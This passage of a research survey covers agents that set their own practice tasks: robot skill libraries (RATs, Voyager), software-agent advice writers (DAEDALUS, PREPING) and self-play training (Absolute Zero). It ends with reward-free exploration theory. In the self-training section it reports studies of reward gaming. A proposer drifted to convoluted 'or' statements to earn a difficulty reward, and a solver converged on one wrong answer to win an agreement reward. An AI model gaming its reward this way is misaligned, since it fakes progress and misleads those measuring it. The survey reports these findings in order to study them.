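This is probably because each policy learned to search for the kind of change that had earned rewards during practice. With object counts, standing in a particular place never earned anything by itself, so the policy learned to look for things to pick up, open or combine, which an empty room doesn't have. With exact layouts, many goals were just places to stand. Moving an object on the way would have spoiled the match, so the policy may have learned to leave objects alone, which would hurt it in a task that requires a key.

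ULEE's policy carried over a bias toward certain kinds of discovery, which came from how Pappalardo defined a goal before training. A fully general explorer would have tried both walking to new places and using objects until something earned a reward, so changing the definition of a goal would have mattered much less.

The evidence is much stronger for locked doors than for large rooms. For Unlock, the gap of 0.73 is about nine times its standard error, and the two related tasks with locked doors show the same pattern. Four runs are enough to establish a difference that large. For Empty-16x16, the gap of 0.30 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. ULEE's exact-layout policies also did better on average in the other three empty rooms, but this agreement is less convincing than it looks because these are the same four policies tested again. Practising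 with exact layouts clearly failed to prepare the agent for locked doors, but it is only plausible that practising with object counts made it worse at crossing large rooms.

Some of what ULEE learned was general. With object counts, it scored above zero on all 14 tasks, and in the smaller empty room it did far better than random actions. ULEE did equally well with either definition on MemoryS16, where the agent has to remember an object it saw earlier. The policy could cope with new layouts, new rules and new combinations of objects, which is more than IMAGINE or LEXA had to do.

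The definition of a goal also affects the main results. On 4Rooms-Small, ULEE did better with object counts than with exact layouts in every test of quick adaptation. This is unsurprising, because most of that set's harder tasks require the agent to combine objects. DIAYN also used object counts by default, but they may suit it badly because its classifier has to identify each skill from the objects on the grid, which change from one world to the next. In the empty rooms, DIAYN's averages were much higher with exact layouts, though its runs varied so widely that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

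Training on real tasks can make up for a poor choice of practice goals. When meta-learning continued with the real goals of 4Rooms-Small, the policy that had practised with object counts was ahead at first, but after 5 billion steps the difference was negligible. An agent that gets only 20 or 30 attempts at a task can't catch up this way. For future versions, Pappalardo suggests that models that understand both images and language propose the goals, so that practice is closer to the tasks people care about.

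## Robots that play before they are given instructions: RATs

RATs (Robotics Agent Teams) is close to Pappalardo's suggestion that models propose the practice goals. Before anyone gives RATs a task, it "plays" in simulated rooms. A language model proposes things to try, writes programs that control a robot arm, and saves the parts that work in a *skill library*, a store of programs for later use. RATs doesn't train a neural network, so everything it learns is in the library and in written notes about its failures. Voyager, an earlier agent, used a similar library to play Minecraft.

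### Voyager and its library of Minecraft programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft through text and code. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's surroundings, possessions and past results, and proposes a task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe. It then writes a program for the task, using functions that the researchers supplied for actions like mining a block. If the program fails, GPT-4 has up to four rounds to get it right, using error messages and feedback from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the system saves the program in a library so that later programs can call it.

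In their prompt, the researchers set the aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and asked for tasks that were new but not too hard. They ruled out building, planting and trading because the agent couldn't see the screen to check the results.

For the external test, Wang and colleagues put the agent, with no possessions, in a new world and asked it for four items that it had not made while exploring. It had three attempts at each item, with at most 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed.

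| Item | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library reduced the number of rounds by about a third, but the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. GPT-4 already contained a lot of information about Minecraft, and Wang and colleagues found that even the weaker GPT-3.5 contained enough to make a Minecraft encyclopedia optional. The test items also resembled things the agent had obtained while exploring, such as a diamond sword, a clock and a bucket of water.

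The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes in 12 attempts to four. This is better evidence that the programs are useful in themselves.

### How RATs plays

In Minecraft, one function call mines a block. A robot's grasp can fail because the gripper is a centimetre too high, so a robot needs more checking and more retries. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, a different group from OMNI's, divided this work among many language-model agents. One round of play goes as follows:

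1. **Propose.** A language model receives the objects in the scene, a summary of the skill library and the results of recent tasks. It suggests several new tasks, such as lifting a tissue box.
2. **Select.** A formula chooses one of them.
3. **Set up.** In the LIBERO simulator, another model writes a file that defines the scene and the condition for success. In MolmoSpaces, a simulator of furnished houses, the robot plays with what it finds.
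4. **Plan.** A planner splits the task into steps and picks skills for each. A checker compares the plan with a picture of the scene, which can reveal, for example, that a drawer the plan would open is already open.
5. **Write and run.** A model turns the plan into a Python program. The system screens the program for errors and then runs it.
6. **Check.** One verifier decides whether the whole task succeeded, using the simulator's records if possible and images otherwise. Another judges each step.
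7. **Diagnose and retry.** If the task failed, a model identifies the first step that went wrong and suggests a correction. The next attempt keeps the parts that worked. The system can also practise a difficult step, such as a grasp, separately.
8. **Store.** After a success, a model extracts up to two general functions and adds them to the library. After a failure, it writes down a lesson.

A new function starts as "experimental". It becomes "verified" once it has been used at least three times and has succeeded at least half the time. If it has succeeded at most a fifth of the time after ten uses, the system hides it from the planner. Every five rounds, a model merges duplicate functions and may draft new ones for recurring problems.

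Failures can therefore add to the library too. In MolmoSpaces, the robot failed to open a side-table drawer in its second round, so the system drafted two functions, one to work out which way to pull and one to choose a suitable grasp. The robot later used both to pull a drawer open during play and to open a cabinet in the final test. After 50 rounds, the library held 27 learned functions.

### Choosing what to play with

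The selection rule multiplies novelty by a measure of difficulty called the *competence frontier*:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{N} \times \mathcal{F}, \qquad \mathcal{N} = \text{average of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(o,s) + 1}}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = 4\bar{r}(1 - \bar{r}).$$

Here $n(o,s)$ is the number of times the robot has tried skill $s$ on object $o$, and the average is over every object-skill pair in the task. $\bar{r}$ is the average success rate of the skills. $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 when the skills succeed half the time, and falls to 0 when they always succeed or always fail. ULEE also favoured intermediate difficulty, but it predicted the difficulty of each goal, while RATs estimates it from the skills' past success rates.

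Suppose the robot has never tried pushing a toy car, and its pushing skill succeeds 90% of the time. The car's score is $1 \times 0.36 = 0.36$. Suppose it has also tried lifting a mug eight times, and its lifting skill succeeds 50% of the time. The mug's score is $0.33 \times 1 = 0.33$, so the robot plays with the car. If the success rates stay the same, one attempt lowers the car's score to about 0.25, so the robot plays with the mug next.

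RATs measures a skill's reliability by the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate, so a lifting skill that had worked in 5 of 12 uses counted as 19% reliable instead of 42%. A skill that has worked in its only use also counts as unreliable, so it remains worth practising. The full rule also lowers the score of tasks that resemble recent failures and can give a bonus to a simpler version of a task that failed.

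Zhang and colleagues published the scores from one round in MolmoSpaces. All the candidates were new pairings, so the choice depended on difficulty. Lifting a tissue box scored 0.62, pushing a drawer closed and pulling it further open each scored 0.36, and putting a cloth in the drawer scored 0.19. The robot tried and failed four times to lift the box, and the system then drafted a function for centring its grasp.

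The two drawer tasks scored the same because the rule estimated the robot's success rate at 90% for both. That estimate relied partly on default values for opening and closing the gripper, which are a poor guide to success with drawers. In the final tests, the robot succeeded at 73% of closing tasks but only 20% of opening tasks. The rule probably overestimated the robot's skill at opening things and so gave it too little incentive to practise.

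### Results on tasks that people set

For the external tests, Zhang and colleagues switched off the task proposer and froze the library, so the preference for new pairings no longer affected what the robot did. LIBERO-PRO has 60 tasks in which objects have swapped places or the instruction has changed, to detect robots that have only memorised movements. The MolmoSpaces test has 40 tasks of opening, closing, picking up and placing. RoboSuite is a separate simulator that RATs never played in.

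The main control was CaP-Agent0, an agent from *CaP-X* (2026) that also writes robot programs and revises them after feedback. It normally builds a skill library, but here it had only the built-in functions. Even so, it averaged 23.2% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with the roughly 18% that *CaP-X* reports for the same six groups of tasks, so it doesn't look like an unusually weak control.

| Test | What was added to CaP-Agent0 | CaP-Agent0 | With RATs | Trials each |
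|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Replaced by full RATs system | 23.2% | 43.8% | 600 |
| MolmoSpaces | Replaced by full RATs system | 21.0% | 38.0% | 400 |
| RoboSuite | Skills from LIBERO play | 40.3% | 49.1% | 350 |
| Real robot: picking up and placing a cube | Skills from LIBERO play | 30.0% | 38.8% | 80 |
| Real robot: swapping cubes, closing a drawer | Skills from MolmoSpaces play | 3.3% | 25.0% | 60 |

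In RoboSuite, the biggest improvement was in lifting an object with two arms, from 5 successes in 50 to 17, although the LIBERO robot has only one arm. In the successful run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the program didn't call any of the library's functions but followed the same sequence of locating parts, working out a grasp and lifting, so the library had served as worked examples. Nut assembly stayed at zero, and passing an object between two arms fell from 12 successes to 10.

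The first real-robot result is weak evidence, because 31 successes against 24 in 80 trials could easily be due to chance. The second is more convincing, with 15 successes against 2 in 60 trials. The robot had no practice in the real world before either test.

### How much of the gain came from play

Unlike CaP-Agent0, the full RATs system has a library built through play and a more elaborate team for planning, checking and retrying. Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of these two differences separately on LIBERO-PRO. They also tested "random play", in which the same team attempted 50 randomly sampled tasks.

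| Skills available | CaP-Agent0 | RATs execution team |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions only | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Library from random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Library from self-chosen play | 32.3% | 44.3% |

RATs' better execution team added 13 percentage points without any play. Self-chosen play added 9 points to CaP-Agent0 and 8 to the RATs team. Most of the headline gain therefore came from how RATs carries out tasks, though play also contributed substantially.

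Random play added only 1 or 2 points, so practising for 50 rounds did little unless the system chose its tasks well. With CaP-Agent0, the gap between self-chosen and random play is unlikely to be chance, given 600 trials. With the RATs team, the 6-point gap could be chance, because there were only 300 trials per condition. Each condition also seems to have used only one library, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the robot played again.

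With CaP-Agent0, self-chosen play raised success by 24 and 16 percentage points on the two groups of tasks that focus on different objects, but by at most 6 points on the other four groups. On one group of tasks about spatial relations, the library from random play had a higher success rate than the library from self-chosen play, 32% against 23%.

Play also uses computing power that CaP-Agent0 could have devoted to the tests. The 50 rounds of play took about 30 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), or half a million for each of the 60 test tasks. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues gave CaP-Agent0 15 turns per task instead of 10. Its success rate without the library rose to 26.0%, below the 32.3% it reached with the library and 10 turns.

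In MolmoSpaces, play added about 5 points with either execution system and made the robot worse at picking things up.

| Task type | CaP-Agent0, no play | CaP-Agent0, play | RATs team, no play | RATs team, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 14% | 17% | 11% | 20% |
| Close | 36% | 62% | 65% | 73% |
| Pick up | 23% | 14% | 45% | 37% |
| Pick up and place | 11% | 10% | 10% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stored skill can do harm when it doesn't suit the task. The library's grasping functions were often unreliable, and one had worked in only 6 of 26 uses when the system retired it. A robot that reuses mediocre code may do worse than one that writes new code for the object in front of it. The full system called at least one learned function in 391 of its 400 test trials, including most of the failures, so frequent use isn't evidence that the functions helped. This experiment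 had no random-play condition.

### How close the play was to the tests

RATs played in the two simulators used for its main tests. In LIBERO, it built its own scenes from the simulator's catalogue of objects and furniture. The test tasks were new, but RATs had already played with the same robot, the same physics and many of the same objects. Tests in RoboSuite and on real robots were stricter, and the gains there were smaller or based on few trials.

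The prompts contained much advice specific to LIBERO. The task proposer had to act like a child of three or four and choose from a list of objects that the robot could pick up reliably. The planner's prompt included a warning that the main camera often confuses cream cheese with milk, and listed typical success rates for different kinds of task. The planner also uses this advice during the tests, so some of the execution team's 13-point advantage may come from the designers' experience with LIBERO. CaP-Agent0 with the library better isolates the effect of play because it doesn't use the RATs planner, although the designers' advice did influence what went into the library.

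The RATs team can also retry a task during a test, so these tests are not zero-shot under the strict definition in the first section. When the simulator records whether the goal is met, the team's verifier uses that record. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to judge this from its cameras.

The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came with knowledge of programming and of what drawers are for. Designers also supplied functions for finding objects in images, planning grasps and moving the arm. This helps explain why 50 rounds of play were enough to be useful, whereas Forestier and colleagues' robot, which started with no such knowledge, made 20,000 attempts. The agents in both conditions had the same model and functions, so these don't explain the difference between playing and not playing. Play added a record of which programs had worked on a robot.

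It is less clear that the robot should choose its own tasks when people could supply them. *RACaP* (2026) describes a system that improves its code on 90 given LIBERO tasks, then stops learning and is tested on LIBERO-PRO. Zhang and colleagues compared self-chosen play with random tasks, but not with a given set like this one. That comparison would show what the robot gains or loses by choosing its own tasks.

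Other methods have since scored higher on LIBERO-PRO. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports 71.0% for a small model trained first on a larger model's attempts and then by reinforcement learning. Its test covers eight groups of tasks instead of six, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *CaAP* (2026) notes that the RATs results use 10 starting positions per task, while the benchmark provides 50.

### SIMA 2: practice in unfamiliar games

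Some language-model agents also use self-generated practice in office and customer-service software, and Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that does so in video games. Unlike RATs, SIMA 2 learns by changing its network's weights. It is a version of Gemini trained largely on recordings of people playing, and it controls games with a keyboard and mouse. For practice in a new game, a second Gemini model sets tasks, and a third watches the video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on these scored attempts.

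The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not been trained on before. To measure improvement, they first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them at first, but by the end it scored above the success threshold on all of them. Its average score also passed that of experienced human players. But the agent had practised these same tasks, and the scores came from the same Gemini model that had provided the training reward. The result shows that the agent can learn from Gemini's scores, but it is not evidence about goals the agent chose for itself.

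In the second experiment, the task setter chose the practice tasks. It was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance, and it could use the agent's evaluation results to target weaknesses. A person then instructed the agent through the game's sequence of technologies. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This experiment is closer to an external test of self-generated practice, but the practice targeted the kind of progress the test measured, and the experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen tasks.

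A third experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 practised mostly navigation tasks in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It then faced different tasks in natural landscapes and beat the original agent on most of them. Here the practice did carry over to new places and new targets, such as a red mushroom, although the main skill was still finding things.

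## Language-model agents that write their own practice tasks: DAEDALUS and Absolute Zero

Whereas RATs saves programs that have worked on a robot, DAEDALUS saves written advice for agents that operate software, such as to-do lists, music apps and online shops. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026, *Daedalus*) designed it for software that comes with no practice tasks and no automatic check of success. A language model's training may cover a lot about apps in general but not the fact that a particular app shows its results one page at a time. Before anyone gives it a task, DAEDALUS practises with the software and writes down what it learns. The agent then reads this advice at the start of every real task, and its weights never change.

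### Turning failures into advice

Several language-model agents share the work in each practice session:

1. An *explorer* tries out the software, writes a task with conditions for success, and completes the task itself to confirm that it is feasible.
2. A *solver* attempts the task, and a *judge* checks its actions against the conditions.
3. After a failure, an *extractor* writes advice based on the failed attempt, or revises its earlier advice. The solver starts again with this advice in its prompt.
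4. If the solver fails at least once and then succeeds three times in a row, DAEDALUS keeps the advice.
5. If the solver never fails, the explorer makes the task harder. If the solver fails eight times, the explorer makes it easier. The explorer can revise a task up to five times.

DAEDALUS doesn't show the extractor which conditions the solver missed, so the advice is less likely to fit only one task. After the last session, a model merges all the advice into one document. Like ULEE, DAEDALUS favours tasks that the solver can't yet do reliably but can learn in the time available.

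The designers supplied the prompts, which ask for short requests that a real person might make. They also let DAEDALUS practise in the same simulated accounts as the benchmarks' training tasks, but didn't show it those tasks. They left out two apps that the main test doesn't use. An agent in completely unfamiliar software would have less guidance about what to practise.

### A session in a to-do app

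One published session took place in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. The explorer looked around for 12 turns, then wrote a task in which the solver had to assign the user to every unfinished, unassigned task in any shared project in Todoist, a to-do app. The solver succeeded on all three attempts, so there was nothing to learn. The explorer then removed the word "unassigned", reasoning that it had made the task too easy by letting the solver skip everything that already had an owner.

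This time the solver failed, after spending 21 turns guessing how to call the function that assigns tasks. The extractor wrote down the correct call. On its next attempt, the solver used the function properly but opened only one project, assigned 12 tasks and stopped. The extractor added advice to identify shared projects by their lists of collaborators and to check every one before finishing. The solver then found two shared projects and assigned 27 tasks. It succeeded twice more, and DAEDALUS kept the advice.

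Free exploration could have revealed how to call the function, but the solver's habit of stopping after one project showed up only because it had a task to complete.

### Results on tasks that people set

Edy and colleagues tested the advice on AppWorld, on the retail part of τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), which simulates customer service, and on AutomationBench, which covers business software. They compared DAEDALUS with PREPING, an earlier system that also writes its own practice tasks, and with a version of DAEDALUS that practised on the benchmarks' training tasks. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

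| Source of the advice | AppWorld | τ²-bench retail | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 44.3% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| PREPING | 56.0% | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| DAEDALUS | 60.2% | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| DAEDALUS with training tasks | 60.8% | 70.0% | 40.0% |

The gains over no advice on AppWorld and τ²-bench are far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on AutomationBench could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 32.1% of AppWorld tasks in all five runs, up from 14.9%. However, DAEDALUS practised only once for each benchmark, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if it wrote a new set of tasks.

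DAEDALUS nearly matched the version with training tasks, but its solver practised more, making 1,225 attempts on AppWorld compared with 592. ACE, another method that uses training tasks, reached 60.5% with only 90 attempts, so self-written tasks are mainly useful where no others exist. DAEDALUS outperformed PREPING, but it also practised more, since PREPING used only 100 practice tasks.

Part of the gain also came from a stronger model's help. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini was both the solver and the tested agent, while the larger GPT-5.4 filled the other roles. When GPT-5.4-mini filled every role, the gain fell from 15.9 points to 6.9.

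Three successes in a row is a weaker test of advice than it may seem. Edy and colleagues reran 81 of the accepted tasks and found that the solver succeeded 66.7% of the time even without the advice. Suppose a solver has a two-thirds chance on every attempt, whatever advice it reads. Its chance of three successes in a row is $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. After its first failure, it gets seven such chances before the eighth failure ends the session, so useless advice would pass with probability

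$$1 - (1 - 0.30)^7 \approx 0.9.$$

The rerun is better evidence that the advice works. With the advice, the solver succeeded 77.0% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 2.1 to 18.5 points.

### Advice from exploration alone

Edy and colleagues also built up DAEDALUS one part at a time on AppWorld. In the simplest versions, the explorer looked around the apps and a model drew advice from what the explorer had seen. These versions had no tasks for a solver.

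| Source of the advice | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|
| No advice | 44.3% |
| One long exploration | 35.7% |
| 90 shorter explorations | 38.7% |
| Solver's attempts at the explorer's tasks, advice untested | 54.5% |
| The same, with advice revised and tested | 59.0% |
| Full DAEDALUS | 60.2% |

Advice from one long exploration made the agent clearly worse. The agent also did worse with advice from 90 explorations, though this could be chance because those results varied more. The 90 explorations didn't produce a gain like the one from 90 sessions with tasks.

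In Edy and colleagues' experiments, attempting tasks added 15.8 points before any advice had been tested. Revising and testing the advice added only another 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers still credit the improvement mainly to testing the advice.

A likely explanation is that exploration shows what the software can do, while attempting tasks shows what the solver gets wrong. An explorer with no task can't tell which facts would prevent a failure and which the solver would easily discover for itself. Unnecessary advice can do harm, because the agent may follow it where it doesn't apply. Even advice from practice caused this problem when there was too much of it. Success fell to 53.7% when practice was extended from 90 sessions to 140. In one case, a model had made a rule too narrow while merging the advice, so the agent read only one page of the user's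 playlists.

However, the comparison changes both the method and the model, since the larger model explored without a task while the smaller model attempted tasks. The advice may have improved because it came from attempting tasks, or because it came from the mistakes of the model that would later use it. Letting the smaller model explore without a task would separate these explanations.

### PREPING: exploration can help, and practice can hurt

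Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *PREPING*, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for every role. Their system keeps a record of which tools it has practised with and what it has found in the software. A proposer uses this record to write new tasks, a solver attempts each one, and a validator rates whether the task was feasible. Only feasible tasks contribute advice. Unlike DAEDALUS, PREPING doesn't check whether the advice helps.

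The table shows average success on AppWorld, BFCL v3 (which tests whether agents call functions correctly) and MCP-Universe (which uses real online tools). The AppWorld averages include a harder set of tasks and a stricter scoring method, so they aren't comparable with the DAEDALUS results.

| Source of the advice | AppWorld | BFCL v3 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 53.1% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
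| Free exploration | 54.7% | 46.1% | 33.1% |
| PREPING | 70.2% | 53.1% | 37.5% |

Free exploration did no harm here, so the damage that Edy and colleagues found does not always occur. On BFCL v3, exploration produced nearly two thirds of PREPING's gain, but practising on tasks worked better on all three benchmarks.

But what the agent learns from practice needs some control. When Choi and colleagues removed the validator and the proposer's record, success on AppWorld's standard tasks fell to 47.8%, below the 69.6% the agent achieved without advice. The system had drawn lessons from attempts at impossible tasks. Restoring only the validator raised success to 78.2%. DAEDALUS probably did well even with untested advice because its explorer had already completed every task.

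Practising with many tools mattered less than learning reliable lessons. The full system practised with 87 AppWorld tools and reached 83.7%. Without its record of past practice, it used only 42 tools but still reached 80.3%. Reliable lessons about those 42 tools helped much more than unreliable lessons about the 66 that the uncontrolled version tried.

### Advice that works for other models

Edy and colleagues also gave each model advice that DAEDALUS had produced with models from other companies. The table shows the gain on AppWorld in percentage points.

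| Models that produced the advice | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +15.9 | +16.1 | +8.3 |
| Qwen | +16.8 | +29.3 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek | +11.4 | +14.5 | +3.0 |

Without advice, the GPT and Qwen agents succeeded about 44% of the time and the DeepSeek agent 81%, which left it less room to improve. Success rates rose in all nine pairings of adviser and agent, although the smallest gain could be chance. Much of the advice must therefore concern the apps, or mistakes that many models make. Qwen gained almost twice as much from its own advice as from any other model's, which suggests that some of it addressed Qwen's particular mistakes. The other two models got no such extra benefit from their own advice.

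### OpenSkill: looking things up for a known task

An agent can direct its search for information more easily when it already knows the task. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a task and searches the web for relevant documents. It then writes instructions for itself, called skills, and tests based on facts it can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It tries the task, runs its tests and revises the skills up to three times. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the end.

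OpenSkill raised the success rate on SkillsBench, which covers 11 fields of work, from 25.5% to 43.6% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 25.0% to 42.1% with GPT-5.2. With skills written by people, the rates were 44.5% and 44.8%. When the models wrote skills in a single pass from what they already knew, Opus scored 23.9% and GPT-5.2 32.2%. On two other benchmarks, which test social reasoning and simple science experiments, OpenSkill beat the best alternative by only about 1 to 2 points.

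Yan and colleagues describe this as learning without supervision because the system never sees the correct answers. But it does see the task, which determines what it looks up and tests. OpenSkill therefore shows that an agent can prepare well for a goal someone has given it. DAEDALUS and PREPING have to prepare for tasks they haven't seen, which is harder.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets itself coding problems

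DAEDALUS, PREPING and OpenSkill leave the model unchanged. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model on problems it writes itself. One model is both *proposer* and *solver*. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing.

For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several inputs and their outputs. The proposer sees some of its earlier problems and a prompt to write something different. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

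A code executor runs each proposed Python program and records the output as the correct answer, so the system doesn't need a separate answer key. The executor rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs. Later it checks the solver's answers. When the answer is an input, it accepts any input that produces the right output.

Rejecting unpredictable programs also limits the noisy-television problem. But with only two runs, a program that prints the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time.

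If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer earns 0.875 when one succeeds, 0.5 when four succeed, and nothing when all or none do. Badly formatted or invalid proposals receive a penalty. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver occasionally gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It measures only difficulty, not whether the solver learns anything from the problem.

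### Results in outside mathematics and coding

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. The mathematics tests are stricter than most external tests in this field because the models practiced only on programs. The table shows average scores for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
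|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| After Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| After Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coding model had the best overall score of any comparable model at the time, including those trained on problems that people had selected. In mathematics alone, several models trained on curated maths problems scored higher, the best at 45.8. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2.

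The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training; the models had already learned from huge amounts of human writing and code. Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model scores 46.7 overall, while Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same starting point.

### How much the choice of problems added

In another version, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, so the model still proposed problems but got no reward for good ones. This version scored 45.4, keeping about four fifths of the 7-point gain. The score fell more, to 43.8, when the proposer wasn't shown its earlier problems.

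*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the coding model and slightly different benchmarks. In mathematics, Absolute Zero averaged 47.7 over three runs, and a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0. In coding, Absolute Zero led by 56.9 to 55.0. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty therefore gave little or no benefit outside coding.

The method that *CompassPlay* introduces rewards usefulness more directly. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed problem, meaning the direction in which training on it would change the network's weights, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient for a set of 32 maths problems from an existing collection. The proposer's reward is

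$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert},$$

which is 1 when both would change the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. The average rose to 50.4 in mathematics and 58.4 in coding. The gain in mathematics could be chance with three runs per method, while the gain in coding is more convincing. The proposer never sees the 32 problems, but they tell it which abilities people want, so its practice is no longer independent of outside goals.

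### Where self-training stalls

A proposer can earn the difficulty reward with problems that are hard for uninteresting reasons. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a long training run on 3,323 theorems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proposer drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of its statements had conclusions joined by "or". These problems lowered the solver's success rate without helping it prove the target theorems.

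To remedy this, Bailey and colleagues ask the proposer for a simpler problem related to each unsolved theorem, and have another copy of the model score the problem's relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. They project a final solve rate 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This remedy also uses goals that people supplied.

The new problems can also become too similar. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied R-Zero, a system like Absolute Zero but without a code executor, and found that its problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, around the time the solver stopped improving. Standard measures of vocabulary did not show the change.

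The executor's filter is essential. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of programs it had written. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 67–71% with the filter, but fell below 1% without it under every reward they tried. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When it was rewarded for matching the executor's output, the training problems filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous. Similarly, when PREPING ran without a validator, bad practice was worse than none.

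Even with the filter, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems qualified for use, mainly because their difficulty didn't suit the solver. Reusing old problems kept the model improving only for a while. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding problems from outside.

Letting the model design richer practice may also help. In *SPADE* (2026), a model writes whole interactive environments and learns by acting in them. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on average than one trained in the strongest fixed set of environments.

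### New ability, or better use of old ability?

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the trained model in 50%. With one attempt each, the trained model is ten times as likely to solve it. With 100 attempts each, even the original model has a 99% chance of solving it at least once.

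Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared Absolute Zero models with the original models they were trained from. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but the originals caught up when both had many. This suggests that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, which still helps someone who wants a correct answer the first time.

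Chae and colleagues also argue that self-training can never produce a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. This is a weak limit in practice, because language models give almost every sequence of words some nonzero probability. The important question is whether training finds solutions that the original model wouldn't produce in any feasible number of attempts.

The theorem-proving run offers some evidence that it can. Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved more theorems with training than it could by making many attempts without training. After 200 rounds, it had also solved more than a related 671-billion-parameter model, though it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and the larger model had made four. These theorems had also guided its practice, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

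The studies that found stalls and limits used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Since larger models gained more from Absolute Zero, they might also improve for longer before they stall.

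## What theory guarantees about exploring before the reward is known

The experiments so far tested agents on whichever tasks the researchers chose, so good results might not extend to other tasks. Theorists have asked how much exploration would prepare an agent for every task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave the first nearly optimal answer for environments small enough that an agent can count its visits to each state.

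### Exploring first and planning later

The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and every episode lasts $H$ steps. In the exploration phase, the agent records what happens but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must compute a policy from its records without acting further. A policy is *$\epsilon$-optimal* if its expected total reward is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible.

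Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm can do this for any number of reward functions after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This is the leading term, without constants and logarithms. The guarantee fails with a small probability $p$, which affects only the logarithms. Otherwise, it holds even if someone studies the agent's records and then chooses the reward function on which it would do worst.

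With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.1, the formula gives

$$\frac{10^5 \times 100^2 \times 4}{0.1^2} = 4 \times 10^{11},$$

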